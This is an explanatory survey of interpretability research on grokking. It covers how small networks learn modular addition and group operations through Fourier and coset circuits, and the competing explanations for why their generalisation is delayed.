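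Next they checked the neurons' output along those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were the product of the cosines of the two angles, multiplied by 44.6, and the product of their sines, multiplied by −43.6. Added together, these are very nearly 44 times the cosine of the sum of the two angles. In each of the ten directions, a single term of the predicted form accounted for between 93.2 and 98.2% of the variation across inputs. This is some of the most convincing evidence in the paper, because there is no reason to expect two products with almost equal and opposite coefficients from a network that had only memorised sums or that used waves in some other way.

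The individual neurons fit the account too, though less completely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of them explained more than 85% of the variation. Nanda and colleagues grouped these neurons by frequency, with 44 at frequency 14, for example, and found that each group affected the logits only through waves of its own frequency. In effect, each of the five groups did the addition separately, and the network summed their results.

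The whole account also predicts the logits. A sum of five cosines, with one adjustable coefficient each, explained 95% of the variation across about 1.4 million logits (113 for each of the 12,769 pairs).

### Removing and keeping parts of the circuit

If the account is right, removing the five frequencies should ruin the network's performance, and removing everything else should do little harm. Nanda and colleagues tested both predictions. The table compares the main results with a loss of about 4.73, the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

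| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than a uniform guess, while keeping only those directions halved its original loss. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five increased the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm.

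The improvements are as large as 70% in the table but tiny in absolute terms, because the original network already gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. Still, they suggest that the rest of the network contributed mostly noise. Nanda and Lieberum attribute some of this noise to leftovers from memorisation, because the finished network still did slightly better on the pairs it had trained on.

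Some of the ablations are stronger causal evidence than others. Replacing neurons or removing directions from their activity intervenes on the mechanism, because it changes a part inside the network and the output weights then compute the logits as usual. Removing frequencies from the logits changes only the output. To do this, the researchers ran the network on all 12,769 pairs, collected the logits in one large table and edited the table. Nanda told AXRP that this kind of editing is a little strange and that people could reasonably object to it. This editing shows which waves make up the answers, but other evidence is needed to show how the network produces them.

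That other evidence is strong for the output weights and for what the neurons send to them, but messier for the step where the network multiplies. Two of the four attention heads approximately compute products of waves, while the other two mainly strengthen the embeddings. Nanda and Lieberum call the details of how attention and the MLP share the multiplication highly convoluted. There are also 79 neurons that no single frequency describes well. Nanda and colleagues say in their abstract that they fully reverse engineered the algorithm. In a later review of his own post, Nanda was proud of the result but acknowledged that some details of even this small model remained unclear.

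Nanda and Lieberum left open why the network settled on these particular frequencies and why it used five or six instead of more or fewer. The frequencies appear to be arbitrary and change with the random starting weights. The main features of the circuit were more stable, and Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results when they varied the number of layers, the share of the table used for training and the prime modulus.

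## Is the Fourier circuit what other networks learn?

Small networks that learn modular addition usually represent numbers as waves, but they do not always combine those waves the way the Fourier circuit does. The frequencies, the number of neurons and the way a network merges its two inputs can vary with the architecture, the training method or the random starting weights. Whether other networks learn the same circuit therefore depends on how many of these details are counted as part of the circuit.

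### A second way to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The standard one used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The one with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

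Whereas the clock has to multiply signals from the two inputs, the pizza only takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For a modulus $p$ and $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets gives a direction at half the total angle. All pairs with the same sum modulo $p$ have midpoints on one line through the centre, though not always on the same side of the centre. The lines for different sums divide the circle into slices. To find the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and an MLP can compute absolute values easily.

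The factor in front of the brackets gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it carries through to the logits. For a candidate answer $c$, the two algorithms give these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Researchers can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, which happens only in a pizza network. The table shows this for addition modulo 7 at $k=1$, using input pairs whose answer is 1.

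| Pair | Clock score for 1 | Pizza score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm works badly when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Using several circles, one for each frequency, helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the clock network still got every answer right.

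With only one circle left in place, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's logits. The clock formula, though wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. Some of the evidence for the original Fourier circuit, such as the periodic embeddings and output weights, would look much the same in a pizza network. But in the original network, the clock's terms explained at least 93% of the variation in what the neurons sent to the output weights, more than the roughly 81% ($8/\pi^2$) that the formulas above imply for a pure pizza network.

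Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. They replaced each table of attention weights $M$ with $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$, where $J$ is a table of ones, and trained many networks with different values of $\alpha$. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with low $\alpha$ mostly learned the pizza and those with high $\alpha$ the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher $\alpha$ to learn the clock. They suggest this is because attention can multiply signals, whereas the MLP is better suited to absolute values and gains more from extra width. Some networks may be hybrids that use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

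Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks passed the test for circular embeddings, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. The embeddings of the numbers in the other networks formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. But the test requires each of the largest principal components to be almost a pure wave, so a network that uses waves can fail if its components mix several frequencies.

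### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where the result of combining two rearrangements can depend on which is done first. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them, with the Fourier circuit as a special case.

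Their algorithm uses representations in the mathematical sense. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition these can be 2×2 rotation matrices, whose entries are the sines and cosines in the Fourier circuit. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings store the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
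2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate $c$, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c = ab$.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, which learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, two representations accounted for nearly all the variation in the embeddings. One is a single number, which is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. The traces of the two explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. They could also recover the matrices $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly from the hidden layer, and removing the 4×4 ones raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. But they did not work out in detail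 how the neurons multiply the matrices.

Networks trained on the same group from different starting weights differed in which representations they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish between weak universality, where networks learn circuits from a shared family, and strong universality, where they learn the same circuits. Their results support only the weak form.

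In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. A typical coset here contains all the rearrangements that move a given object to a given place.

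Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves object A to place 1. The first rearrangement moves A to one of five places, and the second moves the object in one of those places to place 1. A ends up in place 1 only if these two places match. The neuron can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input and the same values with opposite signs for the other, so that the sum is zero exactly when the places match. The neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

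This account predicted that replacing the neurons' nonlinear function with the absolute value would reduce the loss, because only whether the sum is zero matters and negative sums would then count as well. In 128 networks, this change reduced the average loss from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth. Stander and colleagues also found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the single numbers 1 and −1.

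The logits do not show which of the two accounts is correct. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets of this kind therefore gives the candidates the same scores, up to a constant, as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace.

### What verification settled

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. For the standard representation, the weights come from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix $\rho(g)$ only swaps these vectors around. A neuron built from such vectors combines entries of the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is also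 constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors $u, v$, and together these neurons compute

$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{u,v} u^\top \rho(a^{-1} c\, b^{-1})\, v \;\cdot\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^\top(u-v)\big)$$

where $q$ is a fixed vector and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. At the right answer, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ changes nothing, so the first factor is just $u^\top v$. That factor is largest when $u = v$, but then the second factor is zero, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties.

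This also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard one needs a set of only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote programs that use an explanation to calculate a network's guaranteed minimum accuracy faster than trying every input. An explanation that misses something important should give a poor guarantee. On 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues' own explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and its program took about a third of the time needed to try all inputs.

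A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it, so the interventions are weaker evidence for cosets than they had seemed. The dispute is settled for about half the networks, in favour of an account that includes observations from both sides. Wu and colleagues do not claim to understand the rest, although in many of them they could identify how the network departed from their explanation.

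### One algorithm at a more abstract level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, the pizza and the solutions in networks without attention all implement the same abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

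This works exactly only when the modulus has suitable factors, and a prime such as 113 has none. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 14 modulo 113, neighbours on the circle differ by 8, so a neuron might respond most strongly to 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they single out one number.

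The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, six frequencies are enough for a lead of 10% with 90% probability, and for a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five.

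McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, with prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In a wide range of networks, they could replace the input to every first-layer neuron with waves of a single frequency without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, as one would expect if they were approximating the theorem. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings were an exception, and learned about $n/2$ frequencies. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings greatly reduces this number, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

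The networks therefore all use waves to narrow down the answer, but they don't all calculate those waves in the same way. This regularity is real, but describing only what the networks share leaves out detail. For instance, a clock and a pizza have trouble with different pairs of inputs, so a description that covers both cannot predict which pairs will be hard for a particular network. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture, and it relies on Stander and colleagues' coset account without addressing Wu and colleagues' finding that this account is incomplete.

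### How training determines the size of the circuit

Networks that use the same algorithm can spread it over very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. They varied the learning rule, which calculates a learning signal for each weight and turns these signals into updates. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same periodic algorithm, and the team's checks ruled out the pizza algorithm. These networks have no attention, so a lack of attention is not enough to produce the pizza algorithm.

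They measured the size of the circuit by an effective number of neurons,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

where $a_j$ is the overall size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. This equals 256 if all neurons have equally large weights and 1 if only one has any. With Adam, a standard training method, the first layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 neurons were almost unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron received one of equal size, the effective number rose to about 254. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

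The circuit is concentrated in some of the neurons because weight decay shrinks those whose learning signal is too weak to offset it. Adjusting only the weight decay for each neuron spread the circuit out as much as equalising the learning signals did, which is good evidence for this explanation. The concentrated networks adapted to subtraction about twice as fast as the spread-out ones, largely by using previously unused neurons. The spread-out networks were more robust to losing neurons.

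Researchers who find a small circuit therefore cannot assume the task requires so few neurons. Sager and colleagues' results also suggest that the tidiness Nanda and Lieberum credited to weight decay depends partly on the learning rule.

### Other operations and image models

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers on Modular Polynomials* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar structure in transformers trained on other modular operations. The pattern of frequencies differed between operations. Transformers trained on multiplication, for example, used all frequencies instead of a few. Those trained on polynomials often combined the patterns found for simpler operations, but showed no clear pattern when the polynomial could not be factorised.

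A network that shows a spread over all frequencies may still use the same algorithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating, and multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents. Since the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 7 is the same task as adding modulo 6 with the symbols renamed. A network could arrange the numbers on a circle in the order of these powers and use the Fourier circuit, but an analysis that keeps them in their usual order would show many frequencies. The polynomials without a clear pattern are harder to reconcile with a universal account.

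*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the task in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others. When each letter had one fixed drawing, a one-layer model showed the same delayed generalization.

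Kim and colleagues found waves at four main frequencies inside the model. The attention layer carried separate waves for each input, but products of the two dominated the input to the next part of the network. Along directions associated with the correct image, these products had the signs and pairings that the addition formulas for sines and cosines require. When each letter had 256 different drawings, the model seemed to do the arithmetic early in the denoising process and refine the image later. A measure of frequency concentration was a good predictor of when the model would lose the ability to correct a wrong letter. The circuit's main features therefore don't depend on choosing from a list of answers. But the task is still modular addition, which Kim and colleagues chose partly because its solutions were already known.

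### Periodic numbers in language models

Pretrained language models also have periodic number features. Researchers studied these models because they can add, not because their training had included a sudden change. Ordinary addition does not wrap round, so the models need the size of the answer as well as its remainders. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that MLP layers mainly use low-frequency features to approximate the size, while attention layers mainly use higher-frequency features to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is even or odd. Models that learned addition from scratch used only low-frequency features and were less accurate. Giving an untrained model pretrained embeddings restored the accuracy, so the useful features came from pretraining on text.

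In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with about 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a direction that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit. Interventions on the models showed that addition depends on this structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the clock, turning the helices for the two inputs into the helix for their sum. They did not establish exactly how the models do this, and this is the step where the clock and the pizza differ.

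## Does the circuit explain why generalization is delayed?

The Fourier circuit explains how a network can add pairs of numbers it has never seen together, but not why it starts doing so late in training. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on at least 60% of the addition table instead of 30%, training and test loss fell together with no delay, even though the networks still learned versions of the same circuit. With only 10 or 20% of the table, the networks memorised their examples and had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

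Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with induction heads. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to predict the repeated part of random sequences. When they gave it new sequences at every step, induction heads formed suddenly, but training and test loss never separated, because no sequence recurred often enough for the network to memorise it. When they trained it on only 512 sequences, it fitted those first and generalised later. A circuit can therefore form abruptly without any delay in generalisation. They suggest that grokking occurs when a network that would learn abruptly anyway is trained on limited data with some pressure towards simple solutions.

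### Following the circuit through training

To see what happens during the delay, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints with two quantities based on the finished circuit. As in their ablations of the finished network, they rewrote each checkpoint's logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. The logits for a pair then split into three parts:

$$z(a,b) = z_0 + z_{\text{key}}(a,b) + z_{\text{rest}}(a,b)$$

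Here $z_0$ is constant, $z_{\text{key}}$ contains the waves in $a+b$ at the five frequencies the finished network uses, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ contains everything else. Restricted loss is the loss the network would have if its logits were only $z_0 + z_{\text{key}}$. Excluded loss is the loss it would have on its training pairs if its logits were $z_0 + z_{\text{rest}}$.

A network that has only memorised its examples should have a high restricted loss, since it isn't yet using the circuit's waves. Its excluded loss should be low, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and removing five has little effect. Once the network relies on the circuit, the restricted loss should fall and the excluded loss should rise. Nanda and colleagues used these changes to divide training into three phases.

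| | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

During circuit formation, training and test loss stay roughly flat, but excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly uses the circuit even for pairs it had already memorised. The sum of the network's squared weights falls at the same time, and falls much faster during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

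Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the logits combine the outputs of the circuit and the memorised solution. On training pairs, both raise the logit of the right answer. On other pairs, the memorised part raises the logits of more or less arbitrary answers, since training never corrected it there. Suppose the circuit makes the right answer's logit 4 higher than every other answer's, but the memorised part adds 6 to the logit of one wrong answer. The network answers incorrectly, although it already contains a working circuit. If the circuit's lead grows to 5 and the memorised part's contribution shrinks to 3, the network answers correctly. Restricted loss leaves out the memorised part, so it starts to fall long before test loss does.

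The last two phases overlap. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving while the memorised solution disappears, and both changes probably contribute to the jump.

Another limitation is that Nanda and colleagues could calculate these measures only after they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and these generally differ between runs. They say they cannot predict when the jump will happen, but they showed that it followed thousands of epochs of gradual change.

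### Competition between two solutions

Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests the circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier circuit requires, while the absolute-size penalty encourages it to use few.

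*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay more generally as a result of competition between circuits. A circuit is efficient if it can produce large logits with small weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general circuit, such as one that does addition, needs no more weight for 2,000 examples than for 500. The general circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical amount of data. If memorising took one unit of weight per example and the general circuit took 1,000 units in total, weight decay would favour memorising for 500 examples and the general circuit for 2,000. The delay arises because networks learn to memorise faster than they learn the general circuit, and weight decay only gradually shifts them to the more efficient solution.

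This led them to predict two effects. A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on less than the critical amount of data, which they call ungrokking. A network trained from the start on roughly the critical amount should reach only middling test accuracy, because neither solution has a clear advantage. They call this semi-grokking.

They found both. Ungrokking occurred on many modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, where test accuracy often fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence for the theory, because the smaller dataset contains nothing that contradicts what the network has learned. Without some idea of competition, there would be little reason to expect the network to stop generalizing.

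The measurements fit the theory less well. In its simplest version, semi-grokking and ungrokking have the same critical amount of data, but test accuracy was about 70% at around 2,000 examples in a semi-grokking run and at only 800 to 1,000 in ungrokking runs. Varma and colleagues suggest that training may first find a less efficient version of the general circuit, which would need more data before training favored it over memorization. Test accuracy in semi-grokking also did not change smoothly with the amount of data.

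The theory assumes, without explaining why, that the general circuit is slower to learn. This would make sense if the circuit's parts are of little use alone, as seems true of induction heads. The theory also depends on some pressure towards small weights, so if a network groks without weight decay, something else in training has to supply that pressure.

### Weight size, new features and rounding errors

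In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attributed the delay to the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, describes their idea as a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the norm. Training loss can be low at any sufficiently large norm, while test loss is low only in a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights fits its training data quickly and generalises later, once weight decay has brought the norm into that range.

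Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found cases that this explanation doesn't cover. They argue that without weight decay, rounding errors can stop a network from learning before it generalises. Once the network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, without changing its answers. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, if a logit is about 17 below the largest one, its exponential is so small that adding it doesn't change the sum. When this happens to every wrong answer, the right one gets a probability of exactly 1. The loss is then exactly 0, and the network has nothing left to learn from. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

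They prevented it by using more precise arithmetic or by replacing softmax with a function they call StableMax:

$$\text{StableMax}(x_i) = \frac{s(x_i)}{\sum_j s(x_j)}$$

For large logits, $s$ grows linearly instead of exponentially. With these changes, networks generalized on the usual grokking tasks without weight decay or any other regularization. With StableMax, they generalized without the rapid fall in weight norm that normally accompanies grokking, so generalization does not require that fall. Nanda and colleagues' runs without weight decay may have failed because of rounding errors, not because the networks could not learn the circuit.

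Softmax collapse explains why networks can fail to generalise, but it only partly explains why the successful ones take so long. During part of the delay, the network may mainly be scaling up its logits instead of learning anything new.

Kumar and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2024, which Ootani summarises as a transition from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the network's internal features stay close to their random starting point, and it learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the features also change. Random features can be good enough for memorising a table but not for adding unseen numbers, so the network can't generalize until it learns new features. This account doesn't require the weights to shrink, so it is consistent with grokking that occurs without weight decay.

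A late switch to learning features also fits the Fourier circuit, whose periodic embeddings are new features. But in Nanda and colleagues' network, the circuit began to form at around epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. The switch might explain when the circuit starts to form, but the rest of the delay needs another explanation, such as competition with the memorised solution.

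### How frequencies win

Nanda and Lieberum had left open why a network settles on particular frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) answer much of this for networks with a single hidden layer. They trained networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency $w$. Its weight for an input number $j$ was proportional to $\cos(wj + \phi)$ and its weight for a candidate answer $c$ to $\cos(wc + \psi)$, with $\psi$ always equal to $2\phi$.

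The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the neuron squares the sum of its two inputs, as in most of their theory. Squaring creates the product

$$2\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\phi) = \cos(w(a+b)+2\phi) + \cos(w(a-b))$$

The first term on the right contains the sum of the two numbers, shifted by $2\phi$. The output weights must have the same shift to favour the correct answer. The other term is noise, which cancels across neurons with the same frequency because their values of $\phi$ are evenly spread.

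At the start of training, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of training, that these frequencies compete. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if its $\psi$ is already close to $2\phi$. The frequency with the most favorable combination of the two outgrows the others exponentially until it is the only one left in that neuron. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency remains, which would explain why different runs learn different frequencies.

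With 512 neurons, each of the 11 possible frequencies dominated at least one neuron, so competition within neurons doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of its 56. The results also explain less about the delay than about the circuit, because most of the experiments trained the network on the whole addition table, leaving no unseen pairs to test it on. For grokking, He and colleagues describe a stage of memorization followed by two stages of generalization, in which weight decay removes noise and refines the waves. This account broadly matches Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase.

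### A proposed formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to predict how long the delay will be. Their formula is

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \propto \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

where $T_{\text{mem}}$ and $T_{\text{grok}}$ are the steps at which the network memorises and generalises, and $V_{\text{mem}}$ and $V_{\text{post}}$ are the sums of its squared weights when it has memorised its examples and after it has generalised. The rate $\gamma$ is how fast this sum shrinks per step. The idea is that weight decay shrinks the weights exponentially, like radioactive decay, and the network generalises when they have become small enough. If $V_{\text{mem}}$ is ten times $V_{\text{post}}$ and $\gamma$ is 0.001, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the delay should be around 2,300 steps.

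They tested this in 293 runs, most of them with one-layer transformers on modular addition. Weight decay had roughly the expected effect. At settings from 0.1 to 1.0, all 40 networks generalised, after an average of 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1.0. With much weaker weight decay, none generalised within 15,000 steps. Only three out of ten did at 2.0, and none did at 5.0.

Other results fit less well. The formula implies that halving the learning rate should roughly double the time to generalise, so the product of the two should stay about the same. But this product rose sixfold as Truong and colleagues lowered the learning rate by a factor of 20. The delay was shorter for larger moduli, in line with the measured weights, but those networks also had more training examples, which Nanda and colleagues had found to shorten the delay.

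Truong and colleagues' explanation of the shrinkage rate also has a problem. In the main experiments, weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, while the sum of the squared weights shrank by 0.14%. They attribute the difference to the training method, AdamW. But shrinking weights by 0.1% shrinks their squares by about 0.2%, so the measured rate is lower than weight decay alone would produce.

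The formula allows a forecast of the delay at the time of memorization, which restricted and excluded loss did not. In 60 runs with the same settings, the forecast was off by 34.6% on average and too long in 57 of them. It is not yet useful, because guessing the average delay from a few earlier runs would have been more accurate. The standard deviation of the delay across runs was only about 19% of its average. The formula also assumes weight decay, so it doesn't cover the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained without it.

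### Shortening the delay by changing the architecture

If the network spends part of the delay scaling up its internal signals, preventing this should shorten the delay. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) tested a transformer that rescales the residual stream to length 1 after every component and fixes the length of the output weights, which keeps every logit between −10 and 10. Standard transformers trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113 took about 54,000 epochs to generalise. The modified ones took about 2,400 with weight decay and 2,480 without it, and their training and test accuracy rose together.

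The delay also disappeared when Yildirim made an otherwise standard network attend equally to every position. The modified networks still relied on a few frequencies, since keeping only the top five frequencies in the logits preserved over 99% of test accuracy. But this test cannot distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues had found that equal attention leads to the pizza algorithm.

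When trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, none of ten networks with the rescaled residual stream generalised within 100,000 epochs, while eight of ten standard networks did. Yildirim concludes that giving the residual stream a fixed length helps with modular addition because it suits a solution based on circles.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) examined this design in 960 runs, some of which tested every combination of four changes. The table shows the results with weight decay. Each entry gives how many of ten runs reached 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs, and the average time those runs took to do so.

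| Output weights | Logit multiplier | Ordinary residual stream | Rescaled residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 2 runs, 44,100 epochs | 10 runs, 4,500 epochs |
| Free | 10 | 10 runs, 21,900 epochs | 10 runs, 2,760 epochs |
| Fixed length | 1 | 10 runs, 24,680 epochs | 10 runs, 660 epochs |
| Fixed length | 10 | 10 runs, 9,420 epochs | 10 runs, 820 epochs |

Rescaling the residual stream shortened the delay greatly in every row, but networks with a rescaled stream generalised only with weight decay or fixed-length output weights. Rescaling also changes the size of the logits, so Hampton and colleagues could not tell whether the geometry or the logit scale shortened the delay. If it was the scale, the result would fit well with Prieto and colleagues' account.

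The complete design, which also started with waves in the embeddings, worked less reliably in other settings. It succeeded in one of ten runs on subtraction modulo 113, in none on addition modulo 59, and in none with networks of 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers. Yildirim's explanation doesn't easily account for the failure on addition modulo 59, since circles suit that task equally well. But that task also had fewer training pairs (about 1,040 instead of 3,830), and its embeddings started with the same frequencies as for modulus 113. There were no standard networks for comparison on the subtraction task or on addition modulo 59, so both tasks may have been harder under these conditions.

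Generalising early also didn't guarantee a better final network. In two-layer networks, the complete design reached 95% accuracy much sooner than the standard one. But at epoch 50,000, 20 of its 25 runs were above that level, compared with 23 of 25 standard runs.

### How much single runs can mislead

Many claims about grokking rest on a few runs, and Ootani's experiments show why this is risky. Ootani used a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to train hundreds of times. Changing the number of CPU threads alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. This changed whether the network generalised in 49 of 300 pairs of otherwise identical runs. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome in 19 of 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall success rate.

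Someone who made only one run on each processor could therefore easily conclude that graphics processors prevent grokking. Ootani's early runs suggested this and two other effects that disappeared with more runs. The experiments provide less evidence about the length of the delay, because training accuracy was only briefly ahead of test accuracy in such a small network. They do support the idea that weight decay has a best range. The share of networks that generalised rose from 20% to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero.

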